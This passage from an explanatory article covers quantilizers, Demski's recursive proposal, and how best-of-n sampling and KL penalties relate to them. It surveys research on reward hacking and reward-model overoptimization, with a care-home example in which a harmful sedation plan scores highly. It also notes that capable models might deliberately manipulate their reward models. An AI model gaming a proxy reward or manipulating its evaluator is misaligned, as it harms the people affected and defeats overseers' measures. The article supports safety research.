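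Demski soon listed serious objections to his own proposal. Each round can multiply the risk by 1/q, so the bound may be useless after many rounds. It would remain useful if the distributions became safer quickly enough. For instance, if the risk is at most 1 percent in the first round and halves in every later round, the total stays below 2 percent. Demski suggests requiring such a reduction, but the programs from earlier rounds would have to estimate the risk, and a single bad estimate could cause a catastrophe.

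He also doubts that anyone could supply a safe starting distribution. For every capable program that shares people's values, there may be many equally capable ones with different but consistent values. If one random program in a billion is capable and shares human values, while ten in a billion are capable but don't, a quantilizer with q small enough to select capable programs would mostly select dangerous ones. A poor scoring rule in one round can also lead to worse programs in the next, with nothing to correct the drift.

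Demski's possible fix is to sample only small changes to a program that people already trust. Dangerous programs then need to be rare only among its close neighbours. He would also stop whenever the system could not find a clear improvement. But a neighbour might keep all its present values and still prefer a successor with the opposite ones, so the measure of closeness would have to cover successors too. By the end of 2020 Demski suspected that quantilizers were the wrong starting point for this research. A commenter preferred a simpler scheme, in which the system returns to a safe baseline whenever it is outside a list of approved situations, and people extend the list over time.

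### How the sources compare

| Source of γ | Evidence of safety | Room to improve on people | Reliance on a learned concept of what a person would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded plans | Known outcomes from the same job | Small, limited to the best plan on file | None |
| Predictor of the staff | Good where new staff plans confirm its predictions | Moderate, but it shrinks as predictions become certain | Heavy |
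| Pretrained language model | Tests with the prompt in use; mixed origins of the text | Large, through prompts for abler writers | Heavy, including whom it imitates |
| Imitator that asks for help | A proof, for a version nobody can compute | Moderate | Heavy, but doubt leads to a question |
| Agreement among several models | A proof, if enough of them are safe | Moderate | Heavy if the models imitate people |
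| Uniform, or weighted by side effects | No track record | Large in principle | None |
| Small changes to a trusted plan | A track record for very similar plans | Small at each step | None |
| Recursive quantilization | Human feedback, mainly on the first round | Very large in principle | Moderate, as it starts from human answers |

The sources that leave the most room to improve on ordinary human plans have the weakest evidence of safety. The care home needs little improvement in its weekly timetable, so it could collect plans that staff write from the information on the assistant's screen, add a predictor once it has correctly predicted many new plans, and send unfamiliar situations to a person. A company that wants new science from its system would have to prompt a model to imitate unusually able people, or use something like Demski's proposal, and neither approach has a track record.

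A learned concept of what a person would do is easier to check than a learned concept of what people value. The designers can ask Maria to plan next week and compare her answer with the prediction, whereas no comparable test reveals f. But the check covers only situations that Maria has faced. After the first power cut at night, the AI has to extrapolate both concepts from the same ordinary weeks, and both may be wrong about the same plan.

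## Best-of-n sampling and KL penalties in language models

Quantilization is still mostly a theoretical tool, but developers of language models routinely use two methods that resemble it. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers to a prompt, and the system returns the answer that a reward model scores highest. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, developers train the model to write high-scoring answers, but subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from the starting model. In both methods, the starting model corresponds to γ and the reward model to g. Best-of-n has the same limit on harm as a quantilizer, but a KL penalty can let a very rare disaster become common.

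### Why best-of-n obeys the same cap

The system can return an output x only if it has drawn x at least once. Each draw produces x with probability γ(x), so the chance that at least one of n draws does so is at most n times as large:

P(x) ≤ n · γ(x).

A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same cap, so the earlier bounds on exits and expected cost also apply here under the same conditions.

The argument doesn't depend on how the system chooses among its draws, so it covers soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n answers at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) study this variant in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*.

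Best-of-n has a lower average score than the quantilizer with the same cap. A quantilizer at q = 1 percent always chooses from the top 1 percent of γ, but best-of-100 has no draws in that range 37 percent of the time. With exponentially distributed scores, the best of 100 draws averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or about 5.19 points, against 5.61 for the quantilizer. In the care home, best-of-10 and the quantilizer at q = 10 percent both choose sedation 1 time in 1,000, but the average f is 84.4 for best-of-10 and 86.4 for the quantilizer.

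Drawing more answers can recover most of the difference. A system that draws 1,000 answers and picks at random from the best ten has the same cap as best-of-100 and averages 5.56 points.

### A limit on the average ratio's logarithm

The KL divergence of a policy P from γ averages the log probability ratio over P's own outputs, so a huge ratio hardly affects it if P chooses the output rarely. Suppose γ produces a disaster once in a billion outputs, and a policy raises that to 1 percent while leaving everything else in proportion. The disaster is then ten million times as likely, but the divergence is only

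0.01 · ln(10,000,000) + 0.99 · ln(0.99) ≈ 0.15 nats.

The KL divergence of best-of-n from γ is ln n − (n − 1)/n. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this formula throughout its experiments. For best-of-2 the divergence is 0.19 nats, which is larger than that of the disastrous policy, even though best-of-2 raises the chance of the disaster to at most two in a billion.

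A limit on KL divergence restricts the chance of a disaster only weakly. The table compares three limits, and a quantilizer at q = 1 percent just meets each of them. The average ratio is the average of P(x)/γ(x) over the policy's own outputs.

| Limit on the policy | Highest possible chance of a one-in-a-billion disaster |
|---|---|
| No output more than 100 times as likely as under γ | 1 in 10 million |
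| Average ratio of at most 100 | About 1 in 3,200 |
| KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats (ln 100) | About 1 in 4 |

The scores determine how close a real penalty comes to the worst case. The policy that best balances score against the penalty gives each output a probability proportional to γ(x) · e^(g(x)/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. In the care home with β at 5 points, this policy has an average g of 84.9, close to the 84.6 of best-of-10, but it chooses sedation about five times as often. If sedation scored 150 points instead of 98, the policy would choose it 99 percent of the time. Best-of-10 would behave as before because, like the quantilizer, it uses only the ranking.

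### Errors with heavy tails

Whether a KL penalty works therefore depends on how extreme the errors of g can be. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed errors from heavy-tailed ones, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as their size grows.

Suppose 1 output in t³ scores above t points, for any large t. One output in a billion then scores above 1,000. A policy that chooses such outputs 1 percent of the time gains at least 10 points on average, with the same divergence of 0.15 nats as before. If it instead chooses outputs that score above a million once in 100,000 cases, it still gains at least 10 points, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for every heavy-tailed distribution with a finite average, a policy can reach any average score with arbitrarily little divergence. If the extreme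 scores come from errors, the true quality of the policy's output is no better than that of γ.

By contrast, they prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, true quality rises without limit as developers relax the penalty, provided that there is no limit to how good an output can be.

The same division affects quantilizers. Kwa and colleagues also consider an agent that accepts only outputs above a threshold, which is what a quantilizer does as q shrinks. If the errors are independent of quality and have much heavier tails than quality does, the average quality of the accepted outputs falls back to that of γ, so the agent does no better or worse than imitation. It would do worse if the errors came with harm, as in the sedation plan.

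To see which case applies in practice, they examined two public reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The scores of 16,000 answers from a chat model roughly followed a bell curve, which has light tails. A search for the highest-scoring text found nothing that a policy could exploit with a small KL divergence. Using the best text from the search in 1 percent of answers would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average score by about 0.02 points. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

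If errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, optimization should never reduce quality, yet experiments repeatedly find that it does. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happens because errors and quality are not independent, since the features that produce a very high score may also make an answer worse.

### Penalizing the average ratio

A penalty on the average ratio, without the logarithm, increases much more sharply when a policy makes rare disasters more likely. The chi-squared divergence is this average minus one, although some papers halve it. It is about 0.33 for best-of-2 and about 100,000 for the policy that raises the probability of disaster to 1 percent, so even a small penalty weight would rule out the second policy.

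The average ratio also limits how much error a policy can pick up. Let s² be the average squared error of g over γ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard bound on averages of products,

average size of error under P ≤ s · √(average ratio).

Under best-of-n the average ratio is at most n, so the average error is at most s · √n. This new bound can be tighter or looser than the old one, which is n times the average error under γ. If g is wrong by one point on every output, the new bound at n = 10 is 3.2 points and the old one is 10. In the care home, where one rare plan accounts for all the error, the new bound is 6.3 points and the old one is 0.198.

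Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build their definition of reward hacking on a similar idea. They call g a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for g earns less true reward than the base policy. Under this definition the care home's g is an excellent proxy, since its correlation with f over staff plans is 0.99 even with the sedation plan included.

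Their remedy is a chi-squared penalty on the difference between the agent's and the base policy's shares of time in each state and on each action there. Kosoy's quantilal control uses similar shares but limits the largest ratio of the agent's share to the base policy's. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, the strength of the penalty is σ · √(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of g under the base policy and r is the correlation, so a weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty. For the care home, the strength is about 2 points.

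Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and on a language model. In all the environments, penalizing differences in time spent gave higher true reward than the usual penalty on differences between actions. The chi-squared version tended to be less sensitive to a poorly chosen strength than the KL version. Laidlaw and colleagues mention quantilizers as an alternative approach.

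### How true quality changes as optimization grows

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of overoptimization in language models. Human judgements were too expensive, so they replaced people with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the gold model. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models and tracked how the gold model scored the resulting answers.

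The gold score first rose and then fell, under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, the gain followed the formula

gain = d · (a − b · d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the reward model. The researchers chose the formula from results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The formula implies that the whole gain disappears at four times the divergence of the peak. If the peak were at best-of-19, for example, best-of-8,100 would be no better than a single draw.

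Larger reward models and more training labels gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A larger language model started with better answers, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve and to overoptimize, so Gao and colleagues advise against comparing them by KL. Adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence. It had the same effect as stopping training early, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's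 verdicts to measure quality.

Khalaf and colleagues used a 1.4-billion-parameter language model and trained 44-million-parameter reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. A larger reward model supplied the labels, and the researchers added 25 percent noise to them in half the conditions. They scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, true quality rose and then fell as n grew, and a well-chosen n or a softer selection rule kept it at its peak. In runs where the learned reward always conflicted with the true one, it was best not to select at all.

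Their tuning method needs a sample of true scores, so it has the same difficulty as measuring k for a quantilizer. It also relies on their theorem that true quality has at most one peak or trough as n grows. The theorem is stated for every true reward, but it can't hold for all of them. Suppose answers are ranked by proxy score, and all are good except those between the top 10 percent and the top 0.01 percent, and those in the top hundred-millionth. The chance of a good answer is then 90 percent for a single draw, about 1 percent at n = 100, nearly 100 percent at n = 100,000 and close to zero at n = 10 billion. Quality falls, rises and falls again, much like the rollercoaster in the *AISC team report*. A designer who finds one peak therefore can't be sure that quality only declines after it.

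### Drawing more answers without losing quality

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse how far best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy. One part of the shortfall shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The other part, s · √n, comes from the reward model's errors. They prove that on some tasks the shortfall grows at about this rate, so using more computing power to draw more samples makes the answers worse.

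Their alternative gives each answer the probability

γ(x) · max(0, (g(x) − λ)/β),

where λ is a cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to one. Like a quantilizer, it drops every answer below a cut-off. Above the cut-off it favours higher scores, in proportion to how far they exceed λ. This is the policy that best balances score against a chi-squared penalty of strength β, and no answer's probability ratio can be much higher than the range of the scores divided by β. If that figure is 20, the cap is about 21, whereas a KL penalty of the same strength can allow a ratio of up to e²⁰, or 485 million. Because β controls the amount of optimization separately from n, the guarantee doesn't get worse when the system draws more answers.

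They compared the two methods on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics problems (MATH) and the mathematics and chemistry questions from a general knowledge test (MMLU). The true score measured whether the final answer was correct, so it didn't depend on another reward model. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy for the small language model Phi-3-Mini, relative to its accuracy without selection. Each cell gives the result for best-of-8,192, then for the alternative.

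| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 / 0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | 3.3 / 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | 4.1 / 5.6 | 7.6 / 14.3 | 15.4 / 18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | 12.1 / 12.0 | 25.4 / 24.5 | 41.7 / 41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | 13.1 / 12.4 | 16.2 / 21.1 | 21.7 / 26.7 |

Best-of-8,192 reduced accuracy only with the smallest reward model, and only on two of the three tasks. It improved accuracy with the other reward models. The comparison favours the alternative, because the researchers used its best β but did not tune n. Many of the differences are also within the margin of error. Huang and colleagues suggest that the two methods perform similarly here because answers are scored only as right or wrong, and they expect a larger difference on finer measures, such as whether a proof is correct.

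### How much optimization the training data supports

If overoptimization starts where the reward model's knowledge runs out, more preference data should allow more optimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive how much. In their model, each answer's true reward is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The designer has M comparisons between pairs of answers, and the policy may diverge from γ by at most K nats. Ignoring a correction for how well the data cover each prompt, no policy can improve on γ by more than

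σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2M))).

Allowing more divergence than about ln M therefore brings no further gain and risks overoptimization.

The prediction was tested with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The experiment sampled 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score at any n. For the smallest reward model with clean labels, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in this peak. A curve in ln M explained 99.0 percent, and one in √M explained 80.3 percent. Returns to data diminished strongly, but √(ln M) fit clearly better than ln M only for the larger reward models with clean labels. With noisy labels, the fit fell to about 95 or 96 percent, slightly below the 97 to 99 percent given in the abstract.

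For best-of-n, K is roughly ln n − 1, so limiting K to ln M lets n grow in proportion to M, the number of comparisons. With ten times as much data, a developer could use an n ten times as large. The cap on the probability of rare harmful outputs would also be ten times as high, even though the extra comparisons may contain no examples of those outputs. The rule maximizes average reward in a model with bell-shaped scores, and a developer worried about disasters may need a much smaller n.

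Other work presents best-of-n as useful but still exploitable. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure quality by how often an answer beats a competing one. They prove that well-tuned best-of-n is optimal by this measure under mild conditions, and propose a variant that provably removes its remaining reward hacking. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) seeks a pessimistic correction that needs only one reward model, because most organizations can't afford to train several. According to the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a larger n may make it easier to find outputs that exploit the reward model's errors.

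### How far a reward model resembles a value concept

A reward model is the closest thing to a learned value concept that researchers have tested on this scale. It learns from a limited set of judgements, extends them to outputs nobody has judged and makes its worst errors on the outputs that a search for high scores tends to find. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in quality to extremal Goodhart. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps. The falling curves are evidence that a learned score's errors concentrate near the top of the ranking, which supports treating ε/q as a forecast for a quantilizer.

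The analogy has weaknesses, mostly because the tests are easier than the real problem. In nearly all the experiments that use learned reward models, the true score comes from another model, so errors that both models share, such as a preference for confident prose, never lower that score. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that there is also a gap between the labels people give and what they want, which their design can't measure. Huang and colleagues avoid this by checking answers, but a correct answer to a mathematics problem is much easier to define than a resident's wellbeing.

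The outputs are also short texts that the gold model can process in full, whereas a value concept has to be applied to a plan's effects on people, including effects that no description mentions. An average over a few hundred prompts reveals little about an output that appears once in a million draws and injures someone. Finally, the language models in the 2022 experiments were too weak to manipulate their reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may fail for models that can.

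### After reinforcement learning

The cap on best-of-n limits how much likelier an output can become than it was under γ, the model that supplies the draws. If that model has already gone through reinforcement learning, γ includes any harmful tendencies it acquired in training, and the cap does not limit how much likelier an output has become since pretraining.

Extending the cap back to pretrained text would require limiting the probability ratio between the two models for every complete output. Small changes compound across words as they do over repeated decisions. If training makes each of 2,000 successive words 1 percent more likely, the whole text becomes about 440 million times as likely. A modest average KL divergence would not rule out such a large ratio.

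Reinforcement learning can also move a model a long way. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while for best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n. Their experiments used GPT-3 models, so the results don't show how far longer training has moved current frontier models. Neither a KL penalty nor best-of-n gives these frontier models a 1/q bound relative to their pretrained distributions.

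A developer can still treat the trained model as a new base distribution and test it directly, with the same sample sizes as for any other γ. If the model acts as an agent and the system applies best-of-n at every step, the cap multiplies across steps, as it does for a quantilizer. With four candidates at each of ten steps, a harmful sequence could become about a million times as likely as under the model itself.
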